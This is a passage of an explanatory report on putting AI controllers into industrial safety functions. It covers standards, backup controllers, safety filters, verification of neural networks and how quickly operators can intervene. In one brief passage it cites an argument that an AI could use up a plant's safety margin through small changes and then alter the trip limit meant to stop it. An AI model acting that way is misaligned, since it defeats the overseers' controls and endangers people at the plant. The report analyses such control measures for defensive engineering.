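| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can make automatic decisions | Language model writes the trip's logic |
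| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | AI helps engineers to develop a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI controller sets the inflow |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | AI plans deliveries on an isolated office computer |

The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing of the training data. For class III, no known combination of methods reduces the risk enough. One AI system can contain technology from several classes. For example, the ordinary code libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the network itself is more likely to be class II or III.

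The tank's AI controller belongs at level C because its mistakes determine how often the trip has to act. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition gives a nearly identical example. Level C is less demanding than level A1, but a class III controller still has no recognised route to approval at level C, even when a conventional trip backs it up. Level D is the only level where existing standards suffice for every class and where the AI may keep learning during operation.

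This is stricter than the tank's risk calculation, in which engineers could deal with a poorly understood AI by assuming a high fault rate and installing a better trip. That calculation is sound only if the assumed rate is an upper limit and the AI can't disable the other layers. Engineers still have to examine the AI to check both conditions, even when the trip is separate.

### Which rules are in force?

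As of December 2026, engineers have guidance on AI but few finished requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to replace the advice in TR 5469 with requirements. Part 1 will contain the requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a project for use with existing functional-safety standards. Part 3 will give examples. Voting on its committee draft, an early stage, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry, also titled *Artificial intelligence*. Neither entry shows a published version.

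The revision of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the third edition's general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) still lists the general part as in development. According to IEC, changes to the software part include new requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat old tests after changing a program. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

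If the new edition keeps the wording of a draft published by the British standards body (BSI), it will make the classes from TR 5469 part of the main standard. According to the draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, IEC 61508 would apply to class I software, and to class II only in combination with TS 22440. It would not apply to class III software, but the hardware running that software could still have a SIL, so a computer could qualify for use in a SIL 3 function even if it runs a class III neural network that does not qualify.

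If IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, it will refer engineers working with class II software to unpublished requirements. Plants that install an AI controller in the meantime can follow TR 5469, but an assessor has no binding text to hold them to.

Other industries are adding AI to their own standards. A draft amendment described in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) would give railway software developers guidance on machine learning without changing the core requirements. For cars, ISO has published a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, which engineers use alongside the functional-safety standard ISO 26262. In Skoglund and colleagues' battery estimator, ISO 26262 covers the complete function and its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned model and its training data. If the model can't meet its safety requirements, engineers have to change the rest of the system,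 for example by limiting the conditions in which the car uses the model.

### Should AI ever be part of a safety function?

Process-safety specialists have good reasons to keep AI out of protection systems. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, accepts AI in ordinary control as long as people limit, monitor and validate it and can override it. Protection systems must prevent harm after control has failed, so Koelemij argues that the same AI should never both optimise a process and protect it, and that no AI should be able to change trip settings or suppress or bypass safety functions. Otherwise, an AI could use up the plant's safety margin through a series of small, individually reasonable changes, then change the limit that was supposed to stop it.

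Using a second AI for protection wouldn't necessarily solve this. If it were trained in the same simulator as the controller, the two could share weaknesses, and engineers could no longer multiply their failure probabilities as they did for the tank. A float switch is unlikely to share any weakness with a neural network, and replacing it with a more sophisticated device would not make the tank safer.

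The argument for adapting the standards is that simple devices such as float switches can't detect some hazards. A safety function that stops a vehicle for pedestrians has to recognise them, and learned software does this better than any rules engineers have written by hand. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025) that engineers who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that engineers might one day have to explain why they hadn't used AI that would have prevented an accident.

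A standard could also improve work that is happening anyway. Kindermann described people who put data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely, and suggested asking them about requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. Banning such systems in the standards wouldn't stop companies from selling them for uses the standards don't cover.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the choice by letting AI do the difficult job and assigning the safety requirement to a simple conventional monitor. Skoglund and colleagues used this design for their battery. The learned model estimates the charge, and a monitor that measures voltage and temperature can block the estimate before the battery dangerously overheats. They point out that the monitor must catch every dangerous failure of the AI. If it can't, the AI has to meet part of the safety requirement itself, and engineers again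 have to prove that it works.

A level switch can catch every error that would make the tank overflow, so there is no good reason to put AI in the trip. Cruise's car is a harder case. A simple rule to stay still could have prevented the dragging, but no comparably simple device could have recognised the pedestrian in time to avoid hitting them.

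## Can an AI controller be kept within safe limits?

Engineers can keep an AI controller within limits they define in advance if the sensors are accurate and the engineers' model of the equipment is close to reality. They can switch to a simpler controller before the AI causes harm, correct dangerous commands before they reach the equipment, or prove that the AI's neural network never gives such commands. Switching and correction have worked in tests on real vehicles. Proofs are feasible for small networks but far from feasible for large language models.

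### Switching to a simpler controller

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an architecture that combines two controllers with a decision module. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the equipment. The high-assurance controller is a backup that may perform less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the equipment safe. The decision module monitors the equipment and the main controller's proposed commands. It switches to the backup if a command could lead to danger, and switches back once the equipment is safe and stable. Engineers don't have to understand the neural network to prove the system safe, because the proof depends only on the backup and the decision module.

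The decision module has to switch while the backup can still prevent the accident, so the switching boundary must lie some distance inside the real limit. Suppose the tank's backup controller simply closes the inlet valve, which takes 30 seconds, and the decision module checks the level every 10 seconds. Engineers assume the worst case, in which the inlet is fully open and the outflow is blocked. They then add up the margins they need:

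- 2 cm for the rise in level before the next check
- 3 cm for the rise while the valve closes
- 5 cm for error in the level sensor

The total is 10 cm, so the module must switch before the reading reaches 3.90 m. If the valve took five minutes to close, the boundary would drop to 3.63 m, leaving the AI less of the tank to use. Engineers would also choose a lower level, perhaps 3.5 m, for returning control to the AI. Otherwise the two controllers could keep taking over from each other.

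For most equipment, the boundary depends on a combination of variables, such as a robot's position and direction. Engineers look for the backup controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it is certain to bring the equipment back to normal. They also check that the equipment stays within its safety limits on the way.

One way to find this region is to use a Lyapunov function, which, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If engineers can show that the backup always reduces this value inside a certain boundary, equipment that starts inside can never leave. The boundary is usually an ellipse or a similar simple shape, so it may exclude many states from which the backup could recover.

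Reachability analysis can fill in more of the region. Engineers take a small block of starting states and calculate every state the equipment could pass through from there. If all of these are safe and lead into the ellipse, they add the block to the region. If not, they split the block into smaller ones and try again. The calculation has to enclose curved sets of states in simpler shapes. These shapes include states the equipment could never reach, and the excess can grow with every step.

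If the region is too small, the module switches to the backup too early and the AI does less useful work, but if it is too large, the backup may take over too late.

### A delivery robot with a backup controller

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues used both methods for a robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. Mapping the region for one backup controller took about 1 hour and 40 minutes on a laptop. After that, the decision module only had to look up whether the robot's predicted state was inside the region. This took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

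The researchers repeatedly reversed the main controller's steering to see whether the backup would step in soon enough. In 4,000 simulated runs, the decision module looked just one cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The simulation used the same equations as the calculation of the region. The real robot did much worse with the same setting:

| How far the module looked ahead | Times the backup took over | Times the robot broke the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
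|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was correct for the equations, but the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking further ahead made up for this, but the researchers chose how far by experiment, so the result on the real robot depends on testing rather than the proof. Seventy interventions without a violation show, with 95% confidence, only that the backup fails less than about 4% of the time.

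The main controller in those tests was conventional. Jäger and colleagues then replaced it with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and set the module to look 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban test track, the robot strayed at most 0.41 m. The backup took over about once per run, for about a second at most, not counting false activations at the beginning and end of the track.

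A second neural network would make a poor backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate learned components can share the same faults, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

Some designs blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. This makes the equipment move more smoothly, but the commands can cancel each other out. If the AI steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, averaging the two commands can send the vehicle straight into it.

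### Monitoring what the AI perceives

A decision module can only be as good as its information about the equipment and its surroundings. If that information comes from a neural network, engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the network's output against written rules while the system runs.

Yang and Wang built such a monitor for their simulated pedestrian detector. They wrote the detector's safety requirement in temporal logic, a mathematical language for stating what must happen and when. In one scenario, glare from a low sun made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

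The monitor caught 29 of the network's 31 failures in difficult conditions and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. It used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network. These results measure detection, not avoided collisions, because the car would still need to respond safely to each alarm. A false alarm could make the car brake suddenly on a clear road, which is dangerous, and with only 100 runs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3.6%.

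The monitor missed the two cases in which the network mistook the pedestrian for another object, such as a statue, because no rule covered that mistake. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. The monitor can look up which objects are pedestrians in a simulator, but on a real road it would need another way to recognise them.

### Correcting individual commands

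A safety filter checks every command from the AI and changes dangerous ones as little as possible. Unlike the Simplex architecture, it leaves the AI in control, within limits that tighten as the equipment approaches danger.

One common type uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the equipment is from its limit. For the tank, this can be the empty height above the liquid, h = 4.0 − level. The tank is safe as long as h is above zero. The filter limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit becomes stricter as h gets smaller:

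rate of change of h ≥ −a × h.

Engineers choose the constant a. The level rises at a rate of (inflow − outflow) / 50, because the tank's floor area is 50 m², and h shrinks at the same rate. The condition therefore becomes

(inflow − outflow) / 50 ≤ a × (4.0 − level),

and rearranging it gives the most liquid the filter will let in:

inflow ≤ outflow + 50 × a × (4.0 − level).

Suppose a is 0.001 per second, the level is 3.8 m and the outflow is 0.02 m³/s. The limit is 0.02 + 50 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.03 m³/s. If the AI requests 0.10 m³/s, the filter cuts this to 0.03. A request for 0.025 passes unchanged.

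Under this condition, h can shrink by at most 0.1% of its current value each second, so it never reaches zero. An inflow of 0.10 m³/s would overflow the tank in about two minutes without the filter, but with it, at least 7 cm of space would remain after 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes).

The value of a determines how early the filter acts. At 0.001 per second, it starts to restrict a fully open inlet at a level of 2.4 m. At 0.1 per second, it does nothing until the liquid is 1.6 cm from the top. If the valve then takes 30 seconds to close, the level rises by another 1.9 cm before the inflow drops to match the outflow, and the tank overflows. The formula assumes that the valve responds instantly, so engineers have to choose a value of a low enough to give the real valve time to respond.

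### Harder cases for filters

The tank's barrier function is easy to find because only one quantity matters. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) notes that such filters need little computing, but that the barrier function can be hard to construct when the limits are complex. In a group of connected tanks, for example, lowering one level may raise another.

A predictive safety filter avoids the need for such a function by planning ahead. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, the filter checks whether a safe series of commands would still be available after the AI's proposed command. That series must stay within every limit and end in a state known to be safe. The filter repeats this calculation at every step, so it needs more computing power and a rule for what to do if the calculation fails or takes too long.

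Limits can also conflict. Suppose the pump that supplies the tank overheats when the inflow is below 0.03 m³/s. Once the level passes 3.8 m, the tank's filter allows only inflows below that rate, so no command satisfies both limits. Engineers have to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, or give the filter another option, such as switching the pump off. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies a barrier filter to learned robot controllers, and its safety guarantee likewise holds only while some command satisfies every limit.

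Jäger and colleagues also point out that, near the boundary, small changes in the readings can make the filter switch on and off rapidly, which wears out valves and motors.

A filter can also run without protecting anything. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that worked well on a simulated drone but never enforced the speed limit on two simulated running and walking robots. The filter's model of those robots was so inaccurate that almost any command passed the check. Engineers therefore need to test both that a filter blocks bad commands and that it allows good ones.

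Filters have worked on real equipment. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a person raced a car around an oval track while a filter corrected the steering and speed. The filter changed the driver's steering request by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), slowed the car before turns and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged a turn. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds. The test shows that the filter can correct bad commands quickly, but because the driver was human, it doesn't show how the filter would handle an AI's mistakes.

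That filter was partly learned from data, as was the one in *FAITH* (2026). Controllers trained with the *FAITH* filter in place had safety scores of 99.98% in one test environment and 100% in another. But safety fell when the researchers left out training data showing how a backup controller behaves near danger. A learned filter, like a learned controller, may therefore fail in conditions missing from its training.

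### Why the safety trip needs its own sensor

A correct filter can still let the tank overflow if its level sensor is wrong. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.5 m too low. With a at 0.001 per second and an outflow of 0.02 m³/s, the filter sets these limits:

| True level | Reading | Correct inflow limit | Limit the filter sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | 0.07 m³/s | 0.095 m³/s |
| 3.8 m | 3.3 m | 0.03 m³/s | 0.055 m³/s |
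| 4.0 m | 3.5 m | 0.02 m³/s | 0.045 m³/s |

When the liquid reaches the top of the tank, the filter still allows an inflow more than twice the outflow. If the AI keeps requesting the maximum inflow, a tank that starts at 3.8 m overflows in less than six minutes. The filter would keep the reading below 4.0 m, as designed, but a reading of 4.0 m corresponds to a true level of 4.5 m, half a metre above the top of the tank.

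Comparing the level with the flow meters would not reveal this fault, because a reading that is always 0.5 m too low still rises at the correct rate. Engineers could make the filter act 0.5 m earlier, but this wouldn't help if the sensor had a larger error or became stuck.

The safety trip therefore needs its own sensor, such as a float switch at 3.9 m. It also needs its own valve, because neither the AI nor the filter can close an inlet valve that has jammed. *Physical AI* warns that a shared failure of power, memory or measurement can disable an AI and its safeguards together, so the trip's electronics should be separate as well.

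The filter is still useful, since it prevents many of the AI's errors from reaching the trip. But when engineers calculate how reliable the trip must be, they can't count the filter as independent protection against a faulty sensor it shares with the AI.

The filter should also run close to the equipment. In *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems*, Ali, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) accept cloud computing for slow tasks such as long-term planning and training models, but conclude that fast safety-critical control usually has to stay on site or nearby. If the tank's filter ran in a distant data centre, a broken connection could cut it off just when the AI made a mistake.

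### Proving what a neural network will do

Neural-network verification tries to prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. Ordinary testing can only check some of those inputs. For the tank, engineers might want to prove that the network never requests more than 0.02 m³/s when the level reading is above 3.9 m, whatever the other readings are.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Here is a tiny example with one input, x, between 0 and 3:

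y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

If x is at most 1, the second term is zero, so y = x. If x is more than 1, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The output is therefore always between 0 and 1.

A large network has too many cases to work through like this. The simplest automatic method calculates a range for each part of the network and then combines the ranges. In this example, ReLU(x) is between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 1) is between 0 and 2. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a minimum of 0 − 2 = −2 and a maximum of 3 − 0 = 3. This range is valid but five times as wide as the true one. To reach −2, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 3 in the second. The method allows this because it treats the two terms as independent, even though both use the same x.

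Better methods keep x in the calculation by putting straight lines above and below each ReLU. Since x is never negative here, ReLU(x) is simply x. ReLU(x − 1) has a bend at x = 1, but it always lies on or below the line (2/3)x and on or above the line x − 1. Using these lines gives

y ≥ x − (2/3)x = x/3, which is at least 0, and

y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1.

This is exactly the true range. In larger networks, the lines usually leave some gap, and verification tools close it by splitting the problem. They treat positive and negative inputs to a ReLU as separate cases, because the ReLU has no bend within either case. Splitting the example at x = 1 gives the two cases y = x and y = 1. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the tools split only where the bounds are still too loose to give an answer. This method is called branch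 and bound.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main category. It proved the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in the other 1,182. The table shows the best result on four sets of problems.

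| Task | Parameters in each network | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Showing that a control system stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Generating images of a vehicle at a set distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

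The difficulty of a proof depends only partly on the number of parameters. The image generators are much larger than the photograph classifiers, but only five of their inputs can vary, whereas a proof for the photographs has to cover small changes to thousands of values at once. The team that proposed the photograph problems had also removed the easiest ones.

Proofs about small networks have quickly become faster. When researchers first studied the aircraft networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. An AI controller with a few sensor readings, like one for the tank, could be as small as these networks.

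The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. GLM-5.2, the language model that changed setpoints at the plant in Daejeon, has about 750 billion, more than 5,000 times as many. Engineers who use such a model have to rely on external limits, like the safety layer that blocked many of the agents' commands at the plant.

Verification tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error. The runner-up, whose developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had none and solved 3,108 problems. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that engineers don't have to trust the tool.

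### From the network to the plant

A proof about the network alone doesn't show that the plant is safe. Suppose engineers prove that the tank's network never outputs an inflow command above 0.05 m³/s. The tank can still overflow, because 0.05 m³/s is more than the outflow. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a network from verifying a complete control system, where the safety requirement concerns the state of the plant.

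To verify the complete system, engineers have to follow the loop through time. They start with a range of levels and calculate every command the network could give, then every level that could result. They repeat this for each time step, and the errors in the bounds add up. Each extra variable, such as temperature or pressure, makes the calculation much larger.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* by also working backwards from the dangerous states. For the tank, this means calculating which earlier levels could lead to an overflow. If no possible starting level is among them, the system is safe for the period studied. Their method did much better than earlier backward methods. Like the forward calculation, it covers only a fixed number of time steps and the disturbances the engineers included.

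*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture as a practical addition to testing and proof, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. Engineers could combine these methods by proving what they can about a small network, filtering its commands, and keeping a backup controller for conditions the proof does not cover.

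### Hazards nobody specified

Each of these methods enforces only the limits that someone has written down. The tank's filter limits the liquid level, but it would let the AI open and close the valve every few seconds until the valve wore out. It would also let the AI add a liquid that reacts dangerously with the one already in the tank. Engineers can add limits on valve movements and on which liquids may mix, but only after someone has thought of those hazards.

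A hazard missing from the hazard study will usually be missing from the filter and the proof too. This is why Yang and Wang's monitor missed the pedestrian labelled as a statue. Logs of near misses can help, because they sometimes record dangerous behaviour that broke no rule.

### Wrong models of the plant

The tank's filter relies on a simple model in which liquid leaves at the measured rate. If the outlet becomes blocked but the flow meter still shows 0.02 m³/s, the tank will eventually overflow, because the filter always allows liquid in at that rate or higher. If the level starts at 3.8 m and the AI requests the maximum inflow, the tank overflows in just under seven minutes.

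Engineers could design the filter as if nothing ever flowed out of the tank. The limit would then be 50 × a × (4.0 − level), which prevents an overflow even when the outlet is blocked. But above 3.6 m, the filter would allow less inflow than the normal outflow, so the AI could not hold the level there and the plant would lose the use of the top 40 cm of the tank.

Proofs also depend on how well a model matches the real system. One set of problems in the 2026 verification competition concerned the stability of a small drone's neural controller, and used a second small network to represent the drone's physics. A proof would hold for a real drone only to the extent that the drone behaves like that second network. The delivery robot's 11-metre deviation shows how large the difference between a model and reality can be. A float switch needs no model of the flows because it only detects that liquid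 has reached it.

### Processes with no simple safe state

A Simplex backup needs a safe action to take, and a predictive filter needs a plan that ends in a safe state. In the tank example, the backup can simply close the inlet. But some chemical reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops, so the backup has to keep the cooling running, perhaps for hours. If the cooling has failed, there may be no command that makes the reactor safe.

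Choosing a safe action for a vehicle can depend on the same perception system that may have failed. In the Cruise crash, a decision module that relied on the car's perception of the collision would have let the car pull over. Stopping in place may be safe on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway or railway crossing.

Engineers can sometimes create a safe state by changing the equipment or restricting its use. They can give a reactor an emergency tank to drain into, or keep a driverless car on roads where it can stop safely. This costs money or limits what the equipment can do. Where neither is possible, a person often has to take over, and may have only a few seconds to work out what has gone wrong.

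## Can a human operator step in quickly enough?

An operator can sometimes correct an error in time if it develops slowly, the alarm comes early, the right response is obvious and the operator has practised it. At the hypothetical tank, the operator would have between one and ten minutes; by most guidance, that is too short or barely enough. Even with enough time, an operator may miss the error, because people who watch a reliable machine for long periods tend to stop checking it.

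### How long does the operator have?

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm and the danger by the speed at which the process crosses it. For the tank,

time available = (overflow level − alarm level) / rate of rise.

At the normal maximum inflow of 0.10 m³/s, the level rises by 1.6 mm per second, so an alarm at 3.0 m leaves an operator about 10.4 minutes, and an alarm at 3.8 m leaves about two minutes. If the AI could also open a second inlet and raise the inflow to 0.18 m³/s, the level would rise twice as fast, and the alarm at 3.0 m would leave only 5.2 minutes.

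*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which British industry, unions and regulators wrote after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in 2005, divides the operator's response into observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning what to do and acting. The operator must finish all four steps within those ten minutes, before the process passes the point of no return. The tank's inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close, and the level keeps rising for most of that time, so the operator has to give the command at least 12 seconds before the tank would otherwise overflow. If someone has to walk to a hand-operated valve, the ten minutes must also cover the walk.

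### How much time is enough?

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, by process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), gives a rule for deciding when an operator's response counts as a layer of protection. The time allowed for the response should usually be no more than half the time before the accident. It should also be more than 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, or more than 10 minutes if someone has to go out into the plant. The table applies this rule to the tank.

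| Alarm level | Inflow | Time to overflow | Time allowed for response | Does the operator count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 0.10 m³/s | 10.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | Only from the control room |
| 3.0 m | 0.18 m³/s | 5.2 minutes | 2.6 minutes | No |
| 3.8 m | 0.10 m³/s | 2.1 minutes | 1.0 minute | No |
| 3.8 m | 0.18 m³/s | 1.0 minute | 0.5 minutes | No |

The one arrangement that passes has about 12 seconds to spare. Because the operator has less than 15 minutes, Bridges and colleagues would also require a calculation or drill records to show that the response is reliable enough.

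An alarm at 3.0 m may not be usable, because it would keep sounding during ordinary operation if the AI normally holds the level there. Setting the alarm at 3.2 m would leave 8.3 minutes before an overflow and 4.2 minutes for the response, which is too short. The owner could instead have the AI hold a lower level, but would lose some of the tank's storage.

If the operator doesn't count as a safeguard, the tank's trip has to meet SIL 3 instead of SIL 2. The same would be true if the AI's faults always disabled the alarm.

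Other guidance allows operators much more time. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, expects a plant to need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fault, with automatic protection against faults that develop faster (*Early initiation of safety systems*, 2024). To give the tank's operator 30 minutes at full inflow, the alarm would have to sound at 1.1 m. According to APG Sensors' *Response Time To Tank Level Alarms*, the US petroleum industry's overfill standard, API 2350, sets a default minimum of 45 minutes for one category of tank, although owners can document their own response times. The hypothetical tank fills from empty in 42 minutes, so no alarm could give its operator 45 minutes.

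Operators at real plants can also have too little time to respond to an alarm. Akintoye and Harrow cite a minimum response time of 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide. They simulated three faults on a column that separates xylene from other chemicals: a closed refrigerant valve, a blocked vapour outlet and a loss of feed. All three left operators far less time than the minimum, so the alarms did not qualify as independent protection.

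The fuel-storage guidance is more lenient. One of its worked examples allows five minutes after an operator's alarm for the flow to stop into a tank that also has an automatic trip. In another, the tank has no trip, and the company allows ten minutes because it has timed its staff in emergency exercises. The guidance advises planning for inexperienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen that alarm.

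ONR chose a period as long as 30 minutes because people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. It did not derive the figure from measurements of how quickly operators respond. It accepts a shorter time for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already in control of the load and can make it safe by stopping.

An operator who only has to close the tank's inlet when an alarm sounds is in much the same position as the crane driver. But with an AI in control, the operator may be unsure, as the operators at Yokkaichi were, whether an unusual command is a mistake or a better way to run the process. With a clear instruction to close the inlet when the tank reaches a set level, whatever the AI is doing, the operator would not have to decide.

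### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. The operator then takes over only when something unusual has happened, which is when the job requires the most skill.

The operator who has to step in has had little practice. Bainbridge pointed out that people lose manual skills they don't use, and that they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors may never have done so.

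People are also poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An eight-hour shift is 16 times as long. Automatic alarms can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm system fails.

The last difficulty Bainbridge described applies strongly to AI. If a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, a person can't easily check them. An operator can check that the tank's level is safe, but can't repeat a neural network's calculation to see whether 0.043 m³/s was the right inflow. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

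### What happens in experiments?

Experiments support much of this argument, although many of them used students in simulators rather than working plant operators. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to do two flight-simulator tasks by hand while also watching for engine faults that an automated monitoring system missed. They caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People did much better when they had nothing else to do, so an operator looking after one AI-controlled unit may catch errors that they would miss while looking after five.

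People also rely on computer aids when the aids make mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those whose aid failed to report the same events responded to only 59%. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

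Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was greatest once the automation went beyond interpreting information and chose actions. A control system that displays a forecast of the tank's level may therefore leave the operator better prepared to take over than one that chooses the inflow.

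AI support has also been tested in a simulated control room, where Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 people using an AI-based decision support system to deal with faults and alarms in a chemical process. They reported that the system reduced perceived workload and improved participants' awareness of the situation in the scenarios tested. This is good evidence that AI can help an operator during an alarm, but it doesn't show that the operator would notice if the AI gave bad advice.

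A person and an AI working together may not correct each other's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For a plant, average performance matters less than whether the operator catches the few errors that could cause an accident, which most of these experiments did not test.

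### Lost skills

CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. The comparison covered only a few months, whereas an operator might supervise an AI controller for years.

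Practice can limit the loss. Bridges and colleagues recommend training and regular practice for every operator who might have to respond, including those who cover for illness and holidays. CISA recommends teaching staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. Operators could also run the plant themselves for part of some shifts. This would use more energy if the AI is more efficient, and it carries some risk, so the owner would need to choose quiet periods and keep the safety trip active.

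### Alarm floods and uninformative displays

An operator with enough time and skill can still miss the important alarm. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. The refinery used conventional automation, but Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a constant stream of AI alerts and advice can also overload operators, delaying their responses or causing them to misread critical information.

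*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, recommends that every alarm be useful and have a defined response. An alarm that reads "Level will reach 4.0 m in eight minutes: close the inlet" would meet this standard, but "The AI has low confidence" would not unless the operator knew what to do about it.

Even a quiet display can leave out what the operator needs. If the tank's screen shows only the level and the setpoint, an operator can't see that the AI is compensating for a leak. A better display would add the AI's current and past commands and how often a fixed limit has blocked them. This information should come from the plant's own records, not from an agent's reports. Software that tries to explain an AI's reasoning might also help, but CISA calls it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT.

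Operators can become dependent on displays meant to help them. The fuel-storage guidance describes software that warns operators when a tank is nearly full, and cautions that some may come to rely on the warning to decide when to stop filling. If the warning then fails, those operators no longer provide the separate check they were supposed to.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash in 2019.

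The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to act, so it sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

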